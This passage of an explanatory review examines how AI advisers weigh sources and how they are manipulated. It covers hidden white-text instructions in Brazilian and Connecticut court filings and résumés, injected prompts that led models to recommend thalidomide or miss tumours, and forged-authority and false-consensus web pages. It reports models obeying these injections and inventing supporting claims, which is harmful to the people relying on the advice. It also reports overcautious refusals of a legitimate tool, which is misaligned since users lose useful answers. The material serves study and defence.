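Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol did almost equally well when asked which observer had the better record. But swapping the observers' records had no effect on Qwen's choices, while it reversed GPT-6 Sol's every time. Misreading the records cannot explain the difference, because the swap had no effect on Qwen even in scenarios where it correctly identified the better observer both before and after. An operator who tested only whether an adviser can recognise a reliable source would have passed both models.

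GPT-6 Sol's independence effect of 0.7 may not be a serious weakness, even though the number of separate authors should matter a great deal. The two observers in that test had equal track records, either both 7/8 or both 4/8, and GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on which record they had (an effect of 94.3 points). One report from an observer who is usually right is already enough to decide between two answers, while reports from observers who do no better than a coin add nothing, even when there are two and they are independent. A careful reasoner could therefore make the same choices whether or not the reports were independent. Two good independent reports should make it more confident, but the test recorded only choices, so it could not detect a rise in confidence.

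GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether reports were independent. GPT-5.4 responded little to the observers' accuracy, since its choices moved by only 10.9 points when both observers' records fell from 7/8 correct to 4/8. Even at 4/8, it accepted two independent reports far more often than two versions of the same report.

A second set-up compared two messengers who both passed on the same record with two who passed on separate records. This difference shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, GPT-5.4's by 75.0 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27.0. The weight a model gives to whether sources are independent evidently varies with the set-up, so a single score for it would be misleading.

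The same series included plain repetition, in which one messenger states the same record twice. Repetition raised Claude Opus 4.7's acceptance of the report by 17.3 points, barely changed GPT-5.4's (2.7 points) and lowered GPT-6 Sol's by 23.0 points. So the uniform repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues found in older models does not extend to all the newer ones, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Paragraph order carries no evidence when every report is timestamped, but it moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices 43.7 points towards whatever came last, while GPT-6 Sol's moved only 0.2 points.

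### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use what they could already recognise by inserting text just before the final question. This text contained no new evidence. The table shows the swap effect, in percentage points, for the two larger models over all 500 scenarios.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
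| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in a paragraph | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as corroboration. It never specified which answer to choose. Restating the facts helped, organising them added little, and the rule made the largest difference. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, never scored above 0.6 on this measure, but the rule made it respond more to whether reports came from separate records.

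These gains differ from those of the general warnings about manipulation, which mostly made models reject more suggestions of every sort. Both versions of a scenario contain the same two reports, so a model has to treat the two observers differently to get a higher swap effect, and becoming more suspicious of everyone would not be enough.

However, the restated facts were all true and came from the data behind each scenario. For the clinic's comparison guide, someone would first have to find out who wrote it and how often that writer had been right.

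### The look of careful work

Few web pages come with a verified track record, but many describe a method and report statistics. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied how much methods and statistics influence language models when sources disagree. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company would keep, and then gave their own estimates. One source, an analyst, disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied how the analyst presented the claim. They scored each answer from 0, if it matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the analyst.

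A bare claim from a lone analyst had little influence. Describing a plausible method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's view, and valid statistics moved them further. But impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In one example of impossible statistics, a sample of 2,400 customers yields a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to show the uncertainty due to sampling) from 74.97% to 75.03%. The interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly sixty times the reported width.

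All six models identified the flaw in the analyst's claim at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the chat, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in its written reasoning in only 29% of cases, and in about half of those it still endorsed the analyst. Statistical jargon from the wrong field, though it also sounded technical, had almost no influence.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce only blanket scepticism, because any prompt that reduced a model's reliance on impossible statistics also reduced its reliance on valid ones. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.04 when they were valid. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. But writing such a checklist requires knowing in advance what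 an adversary will fake.

### From invented sources to real ones

Invented scenarios let researchers change one feature at a time, so they can show that a feature can affect a model's choice and that the size of the effect differs between models. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary advice. A model asked about knees has already learned a great deal about hospitals and steroid injections. Real pages also aren't laid out as matching tables, and the model isn't limited to two answers.

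*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. For instance, ten favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

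A model's preference for some sites over others could outweigh the user's stated needs. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% with two neutral sites.

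Part of that gap may reflect real differences that the list of requirements missed, so the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of items without changing the descriptions. A favoured name raised selection for every model in every domain, by 38.5 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash in shopping and by 9.7 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash with academic papers. The influence of a source's name therefore carries over from invented sources to real ones, at least for choosing between items, which is a different kind of decision from whether to believe a medical claim.

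Models may acquire these preferences by learning a shortcut. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices in which one of two invented shops offered the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models picked that shop in 70% to 75% of cases even when the products were equally good. Models seem to rely on the shortcut more when information is missing. When a listing omitted the price, they sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by claiming that it is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested. An adviser that can read only a search snippet about the clinic also lacks information, and may fill the gaps with similar assumptions.

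Real names, unlike invented ones, also carry reputations for particular subjects. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve older models near-identical content under different names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision, which is sensible. But recognition depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name and in 53% under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators can exploit a model that relies on how a name looks, and their attempts to make models disregard the source largely failed.

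The medical evidence is closest to the patient's situation. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that tested models on real hospital discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added, and on common health myths from Reddit. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that models accepted false information in about 32% of cases overall and almost 47% when it appeared in a discharge summary. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to the apparent authority of the source. That is plausible, but the summaries and the Reddit posts contained different claims, and the models' training data may have included many corrections of the common myths.

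*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested the effect of a specialist's endorsement by presenting the same wrong diagnosis with and without it. The endorsement multiplied by 2.92 the odds that a model would agree with the wrong diagnosis, and average accuracy across five models fell to 35.5%. The models reported being about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a reader could not have used that confidence to find the errors.

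## Hidden instructions in documents given to an adviser

In the tests described so far, a person could have read every word that the model read. A document can also contain text that the model reads but no human reader sees. Hiding text is most useful for instructions, because a person who saw an order addressed to an AI system would immediately recognize an attempt to manipulate it, but might not notice a false claim among true ones.

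### How a person and a model come to read different documents

A PDF file stores text as runs of characters, each with a font, size, colour and position, which a viewer program uses to draw the page. If the characters and the background are both white, the viewer still draws the text, but the reader sees only blank space.

Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for Brazilian lawyers, that most AI systems extract a document's stored characters directly and treat colour, size and position as secondary. In the extracted plain text, a white sentence in tiny type looks exactly like the sentences around it. The software then adds this text to the sequence of tokens that holds the operator's instructions and the user's question. Nothing in that sequence records that a person could not have seen the white sentence.

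Web pages can also hide text from human readers. A styling rule in the page's code can stop the browser from displaying text, but a program that reads the code still collects it. Text can be placed beneath an image, beyond the edge of the visible page, or in the metadata, which are fields stored with a file, such as its title and keywords. Metadata reaches the model only if the software passes it on.

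Readers can reveal white text hidden in a PDF by copying all of the document's contents into a plain text editor, where the text appears in black. Sagin advises lawyers to do this with an opponent's filing before they give it to a chatbot.

Some software works from a picture of the page instead, using optical character recognition (OCR) to identify letters by their shape. Sagin is surely right that OCR can't pick up white text on white paper, because the letters have no shape in a picture, although *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (Harris Beach Murtha, 2026) says it can. But this protects few people, since most tools use the stored characters whenever a file has them. Light grey type does leave a mark, which software may read and a busy person may miss.

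Invisible text often has a legitimate purpose. Many scanned documents contain a hidden layer of recognised text so that people can search them, and web pages include image descriptions for blind readers. An adviser that refused every file with hidden text would reject many harmless ones.

People normally check an adviser's summary by comparing it with the source. Hidden text weakens this check because the source looks harmless. A careful reader can still notice that the summary of a legal brief skips the brief's weakest argument, but nothing visible on the page will explain why. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned courts in 2025 that one party could use hidden text to guide the court's software without the judge or the other side ever knowing. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes his warning.

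### A labour claim in Brazil

Within a year, litigants had tried hiding instructions in court filings. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on an ordinary employment claim worth about R$842,500. The worker's petition contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any artificial intelligence to contest the petition only superficially and not challenge the petition's documents, whatever command it received.

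Because it is the defendant who contests a petition, the hidden sentence would have done the most damage if the defendant's lawyer had asked a chatbot to draft a reply and received a weak one. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* quotes a translation of the ruling, in which the judge found that the worker's lawyers were targeting any AI system that the opposing party or the court might use.

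The court had such a system, Galileu, a generative AI tool that a regional labour court in southern Brazil developed and that labour courts now use nationally. According to the regional court's statement, which AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces in English, Galileu detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and excluded it from its processing. The judge then examined the text before taking any action.

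Sagin instead credits the judge with noticing something odd about the document, and warns that Brazilian courts rely mainly on human review rather than filters. The court that built Galileu has an obvious interest in the other version, but its account is more detailed, and Zeller's description of the ruling supports it.

The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000, and reported them to the bar. Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the judge reasoned that lawyers who sabotage the court lose that protection. The defendant never appeared, so nobody drafted a reply that the hidden sentence could have weakened, but the judge considered the offence complete once the lawyers had filed the document. The worker still won part of the claim.

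More Brazilian cases followed. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reported in June that the bar in the state of Rondônia had suspended a lawyer under investigation for hiding commands in a petition. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a lawyer in Bahia whose hidden prompt Galileu also caught. By then the Conselho Nacional de Justiça had responded to the problem with national guidance to the courts, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de Junho de 2026* (2026).

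### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the first known American case, a litigant hid instructions for AI models in a court filing, but no AI system at the court was involved. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. The chief clerk had denied Elliott's request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond as the rules require. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a new motion with instructions in tiny white text under the heading and again at the end. They directed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the motion and work towards reversing the denial.

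According to Harris Beach Murtha, Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank stretches while reading the file on paper, looked more closely and found the hidden text. Spader wrote in his ruling that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review records, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The defendant's lawyers may have used AI, since many lawyers now run incoming documents through a chatbot, but no account of the case reports that they did.

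The court ordered Elliott to explain the text and warned against hiding any more. Elliott then hid jokes and a link to a cartoon in further filings. On 6 August Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically but let the suit continue, so Elliott must now bring paper to the clerk's office. Filing on paper also removes the stored characters that let software read white text, but Elliott pointed out to 404 Media that light grey text could survive printing and scanning.

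Elliott defended the hidden text as an audit of the court's AI. On this account, either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI system would come across it and so reveal that the court was using one. This leaves out the most important outcome, in which a system obeys the text and the judge reads a slanted summary without knowing why. The text was also poorly worded for an audit, because it asked for agreement with the motion. The answer would look like ordinary agreement, so it could not show whether a machine had read the file.

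Spader objected to the secrecy, not to litigants using AI, and wrote that AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* highlights the ruling's comparison with a private communication to the judge, which the other side cannot see and so cannot answer. On that reasoning, an openly one-sided brief is acceptable even if it sways an AI system, because the opponent can read it and reply.

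404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. Asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that ChatGPT resisted the injection. The motion may have been so bad that any reader would have rejected it, and 404 Media did not compare the result with a ruling on a clean copy. A model's description of what influenced it can also be wrong.

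Even if ChatGPT did ignore the text, reporting it is more useful. The Brazilian judge could act because Galileu raised an alert. An adviser that ignores a hidden command without mentioning it gives sound advice on the document, but the decision maker doesn't learn that the document's writer tried to cheat.

Cases like these cannot show how often hidden instructions succeed, because the resulting advice would look ordinary. An auditor might be able to count the attempts in Brazil. Sagin reports that the country's national store of court records held about 3.6 billion documents in 2023, all converted to plain text. The converted text would still contain any hidden sentences but not the colour that hid them, so the auditor would have to search for wording addressed to AI systems.

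### Résumés and manuscripts

Hiring already has such a count. The Duke University analysis described earlier found hidden instructions in at least 2,000 résumés on a single platform.

The ranking experiment by Baxi and colleagues gives the best indication of how much a hidden instruction can achieve. An instruction to put one candidate first raised that résumé by 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. One of ten equal candidates would have an average rank of 5.5 by chance. If the employer interviews three people, a gain of 4.1 places would make an interview almost certain by bringing the candidate to about 1.4, while a gain of 2.4 would leave the candidate on the borderline at about 3.1. Real applicants differ in quality, so the same instruction would probably do less for a weak one. It would also do less if several applicants used it, since only one can come first.

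If a scientist hides instructions in a manuscript under peer review, a reviewer who discovers them through a chatbot may be less likely to complain. A reviewer who was supposed to read the paper personally would have to admit to using the chatbot.

### Experiments on medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured the success of prompt injection attacks by comparing conversations with and without an attack. They simulated patients talking to three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In each of twelve scenarios, the patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. The model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice at the sixth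 turn.

Each model went through each scenario three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. In each attack, a program added text to the patient's message at the third turn, rather than to a document or web page. In seven scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's case to make red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone seem a natural choice. In the other five, which the researchers classed as extremely harmful, it supplied invented guidelines or invented meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). In one of those five scenarios, the text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

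An attack succeeded if the model made an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation at the fourth turn.

| Model | Unsafe at the fourth turn | Unsafe at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control conversations (3.7%) produced an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, so the added text caused most of the failures. But the overall success rate of the attacks combines very different harms. Red ginseng was the target in 45 of the 108 attacked conversations, and all 45 attacks succeeded. Recommending ginseng to someone with high blood pressure is bad advice, but much less dangerous than recommending thalidomide in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, while the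 other two models recommended it every time.

Lee and colleagues report success rates of 91.7% (33 of 36) for extremely harmful scenarios and 93.3% (42 of 45) for high-harm scenarios. These results appear to be swapped. Each scenario was run three times on each of three models, so the five extremely harmful scenarios should total 45 conversations and the four high-harm scenarios 36. The failures they describe also suggest a swap, since the only three in the extremely harmful group were Claude's refusals of thalidomide. The correct rate for extremely harmful scenarios is therefore probably 93.3%, which makes no practical difference.

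At the sixth turn, half of the attacked opioid conversations still contained an inappropriate recommendation, but so did 10 of the 36 opioid controls (28%), so the attack accounts only for the rise from 28% to 50%. For ginseng, 41 of 45 recommendations remained after the patient asked about safety.

In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. The attack simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, which inserted hidden instructions before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. None recommended it in the controls. With only five runs, a model that failed every time could have a true failure rate as low as about 48% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval), which would still be alarming for this drug.

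The attacker's words appeared to the model as if the patient had typed them. Trusting the user is not quite the same mistake as obeying a stranger's web page. But an adviser should not recommend thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, whoever asks for it, so the result still shows a serious failure of medical judgement. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the commands from that of the invented studies, because no condition contained the studies alone.

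In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker still more control by putting malicious instructions in the prompt itself. They asked models for advice on real patients' notes. GPT-4o's recommendation rate fell from 88% to 6% for vaccines, and rose from 1% to 61% for dangerous drug combinations and from 30% to 94% for MRI scans.

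A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's, unless it has learned whose instructions to follow. In that study, the general-purpose Llama-2 7B recommended dangerous drug combinations for 97% of patients when attacked, while PMC-Llama 13B, a model trained on medical text, did so for only 11%. Yang and colleagues attributed PMC-Llama's lower rate to its poor ability to interpret instructions. They also found that GPT-4o was no more robust than the older GPT-4, and that Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models.

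### Instructions inside medical images

Many models now read images as well as text, so a command can be hidden in a scan. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and images of stained tissue. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, and recorded whether it reported the tumour.

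The injected text told the model to describe the organ as healthy. It appeared in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before. Text within images was large and clear, low in contrast, or tiny. The last two are hard for a person to notice. The researchers ran 594 attacks.

| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
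| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The paper's "attack success rate" is roughly the difference between the two columns and ranges from 33% to 67%. This measure is stricter than counting every missed tumour as a success. The distinction matters because, even without an attack, the models missed so many tumours that none was fit to rule out cancer.

Hiding the text did not much reduce its effect on GPT-4o or Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% with clear text to 33% with low-contrast text. A plausible explanation is that these models could not read the faint letters. If so, a model with sharper vision would be easier to attack this way. Converting a document to an image before the adviser reads it removes white text but not faint text.

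The command did less harm when placed in the preceding image than in the scan. An instruction to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not protect the other three models. A second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content, did not reliably protect any of the models.

It is less clear who would carry out such an attack. A litigant or job applicant gains directly from a favourable answer, but few people gain from a missed tumour. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that the attackers could be blackmailers, malicious insiders or states engaged in cyber warfare. They point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside, sometimes on an unprotected disc, so an attacker would not need to break into the hospital or the model.

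### Why the measured rates differ so much

Injected instructions usually worked in the medical experiments, but in the search experiment by Chen and colleagues, commands hidden in the code of web pages worked in only 0.3% of cases. The main difference between the experiments was where the attacker put the text.

| Study | Position of the attacker's text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The main prompt | GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations fell from 88% to 6% |
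| Lee and colleagues | The patient's own message | 94.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Clusmann and colleagues | The prompt or an image supplied by the user | Models missed 57% to 92% of tumours |
| Chen and colleagues | The code of a retrieved web page | 0.3% of attacks succeeded |

Models follow hidden commands less often when the commands appear in text they should only assess, such as a retrieved page, than in text they should obey, such as the user's message. Training teaches models to distrust commands in retrieved pages, but this doesn't protect them from commands inserted into the user's own message. The clinic selling knee injections can edit its web page but not the patient's messages, so Chen's figure is the better guide to what it could achieve with a hidden command. Lee's figure is the better guide to what a malicious browser extension could achieve, because an extension can alter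 the patient's messages.

An uploaded document falls somewhere between the two. The user chose to supply it, and some software pastes its text into the user's message, so the model may have little to help it tell which words the user wrote. Neither figure necessarily holds for a résumé or a court filing.

The age of the models also matters, though less than it may seem. Two of Lee's three small models date from 2024 and the third from early 2025, while Chen's thirteen include 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were new or recent when Lee and colleagues tested them, and 14 of 15 attacks through the user's message still worked. The newest models may resist such attacks better, but a low success rate for attacks through web pages is not evidence that they do.

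The attacks also differed in sophistication. Lee and colleagues tailored each text to its scenario and refined their method before testing the leading models, while Chen and colleagues used the same text against every model. The commands in the two court filings were cruder still, since they openly addressed an AI system and demanded a result. Sagin notes that advanced models increasingly resist simple injections, but that none is immune. Techdirt reports that in lawyers' informal trials, some models noticed and flagged the hidden text and others did not.

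Finally, a rate for one attempt understates what an attacker can do with many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 26% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 95%. Repeating identical text would give a lower chance, because a model that rejects it once will probably reject it again. An attacker who adjusts each attempt based on earlier results would have a higher chance.

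Every search that retrieves a web page with a hidden command gives the command another chance to work, with no further effort from the page's owner. If 100,000 searches retrieved the page, a success rate of 0.3% would mean 300 corrupted answers. A litigant or job applicant usually submits a document only once, but can test it on a public chatbot first. Testing helps most if the reader's adviser runs on the same model. It can also show that a trick is not worth the risk, which Elliott might have learned from a single upload to ChatGPT like 404 Media's.

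## False evidence planted where an adviser will find it

Chen and colleagues hid two kinds of text in the same invisible parts of a web page. One kind ordered the adviser to promote a product, and the other stated invented facts in the product's favour. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the orders succeeded in one of 44 cases and the invented facts in eight. A model trained to distrust commands in retrieved pages can't treat every factual statement as an attack.

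### Retrieval and influence

Planted evidence corrupts advice only if a search returns it and it then sways the answer. The probability of success is therefore

P(retrieved) × P(answer corrupted | retrieved).

PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2025) was an early attack of this kind. It targeted retrieval-augmented generation, in which software picks passages from a stored collection and gives them to a model along with the question. Luo and Chen (2026) recount in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* that a handful of passages written for one question could make the model give the attacker's answer instead of its own. The attacker must be able to add passages to the collection, which an outsider usually cannot do with a private one such as a hospital's library. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a new page has to compete for a place in the search results.

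### Forged authority and false agreement

Chen and colleagues' SearchGEO test measures only the second term. In every attacked case, the first search returned planted pages, either in first place or in the top three of ten. The questions, eleven in each of the four fields, covered topics such as diabetes supplements, investment funds, tenants' rights and password managers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages to match the real results in quality, and human reviewers removed repeated phrases and names that might have revealed the pages as planted. In 572 runs without planted pages, no model recommended an attacker's product.

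| Attack | What the attacker plants | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Commands in invisible parts of a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | Invented evidence in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the search summary that the page never makes | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page that poses as an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
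| False consensus | Three pages of different types that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority and citation chain | A forged authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The last two attacks, false consensus and the citation chain, both use three pages. The citation chain did better on average, and it did at least as well as false consensus on all ten models outside the Gemini family. It should have been less convincing, because its review and forum post openly depend on the first page and so add little evidence of their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they recommend an unfamiliar product.

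The average success rate across the six attacks was about 22% for consumer IT, 19% for law, 7% for health and 5% for finance. Health advice was still vulnerable to the citation chain, which succeeded in 23.1% of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the planted products, though its true rate could be as high as about 1%. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed two in 264 attacked cases. The two models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini ran only 1.4 searches per question on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training.

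Prior knowledge can't help a model judge something new. In the smaller test on software add-ons, three planted pages recommended an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten cases and gave the user the command to install it, while Claude never accepted it. But Claude's caution also led it to wrongly reject OpenClaw, as described earlier. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on would only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate but still withheld a useful answer in three of the four.

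### Separate voices and repeated ones

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages, testing only Gemini 3 Flash. False consensus succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing the same forged institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. Each added page or copy replaced one honest result in the list of ten, so the loss of honest results cannot explain why false consensus succeeded more often with more pages.

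The flat result for copies seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, whose models moved 30 points towards a claim when the same table appeared twice. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Schuster's models were older and read only two tables, so a second copy raised one side's share of the text from a half to two thirds. Among ten search results, a second copy raises it only from about a tenth to a fifth. Schuster also measured small shifts in probability between two dates, while SearchGEO counts only outright recommendations of an unknown product, so its count might not show a modest effect from repetition.

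The two tests also differ in what counts as an additional source. In SearchGEO, each new page had its own apparent author and its own wording. Schuster's comparison kept the text the same and varied only the number of users. Two users posting identical tables had only 3.9 points more effect than one user whose table appeared twice. So the rise from 39% to 77% may be due more to the new text than to the additional apparent authors. An attacker with a language model can produce both with little effort, but the distinction matters for defence because software can remove exact copies much more easily than it can trace three differently worded pages to one author.

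### Damage that a success rate misses

An attack that fails to win an endorsement can still move the answer, as the earlier figure of 15% for failed citation chains showed. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but eight of its 264 answers still moved by at least 0.3 towards the attacker's claim. Some attacks instead made answers more cautious than they were without planted pages.

Asking the adviser to check its own work would catch little of this. For the consumer IT questions, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1, without telling it about the attack. The models rated their corrupted answers 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini, acting as an outside judge, rated them 0.30. For answers the attack had not corrupted, the two ratings were close (0.80 and 0.75).

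Warning the models made the attacks somewhat less successful. The researchers gave three of the more vulnerable models a prompt that ranked kinds of evidence, asked for two or three independent sources behind each claim, and described the signs of injected instructions. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. But an attacker with three pages already appears to meet a requirement for three sources, and the prompt did not help Gemini 3 Flash against the citation chain, which succeeded 68.2% of the time with the prompt and 65.9% without it.

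The surrounding software also mattered. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up lowered the success rate of forged authority against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7, but raised it from 27.3% to 59.1% against Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues did not identify the cause. Because the effect differed between models, an operator has to test the model and its software together.

### Real reviews of an invented brand

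SearchGEO's planted pages were entirely fabricated, but Luo and Chen (a different Chen) tested a much less noticeable change. They saved ten real search results for each of 225 products and, in the top three pages, replaced the most prominent brand name with an invented one, leaving everything else unchanged. Twelve models then made recommendations from these pages, mostly in Chinese. The invented brand appeared in 42.7% of answers on average, ranging from 13.3% to 73.8%. When it appeared, it was the top recommendation 57% of the time.

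The models ranked very differently here than in SearchGEO. Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily misled model in SearchGEO, was the most resistant here, at 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 49.8%, compared with 0.0% in SearchGEO.

The most likely explanation is that the two models rely on different defences. Claude had rejected SearchGEO's pages because they looked coordinated, but a brand swap inside a genuine review shows no sign of coordination. Luo and Chen's results support this, since entirely fabricated reviews worked more often than brand swaps on eleven of the twelve models, and the exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have favoured familiar brands. In ten of the fifteen product categories it recommended the fake at most once in fifteen questions, but for restaurants it did so eight times. The tasks also differed, since Luo and Chen's models could not search again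 and any appearance of the fake in the recommended list counted as a successful attack.

Other models followed the same pattern across categories. The fake succeeded in 81.7% of restaurant questions and 22.8% of questions about phones and computers. The more the models agreed on a category's real brands when asked without search results, the less often they were fooled (a correlation of −0.65). A local clinic with its own brand of injection is closer to the restaurant category than to phones and computers.

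A single altered page sometimes fooled a model in Luo and Chen's tests, which covered six open-weight models and only digital products. An altered page in first place fooled the two weakest models 27% of the time, but one in second to tenth place fooled the six models only 1% to 4% of the time. In SearchGEO, moving three planted pages from the top of the list to the bottom had no significant effect. This may be because three pages that agree are noticeable anywhere in the list, unlike a single mention. SearchGEO's comparison was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

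The fooled models often added false evidence of their own to the attacker's, so a decision maker would see both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a screen protector from an invented brand and added that technical communities often recommended it, a claim that appeared on none of the altered pages. Across the models, fooled answers contained 1.5 to 11 times as many such phrases as answers that resisted.

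Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably prevent models from being fooled. Two small models were fooled 18 and 9 percentage points more often with it switched on than with it off. When a model mentioned the fake evidence and rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it was fooled, though detecting something odd would naturally lead a model to write more.

Unlike the warning in SearchGEO, Luo and Chen's sceptical prompt made models easier to fool. It told them to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources. The rate at which models were fooled rose by 10.5 points on average and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the prompt drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have passed over. The instruction about agreement may also have backfired, because three altered pages agreed with each other.

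### An attacker who keeps editing

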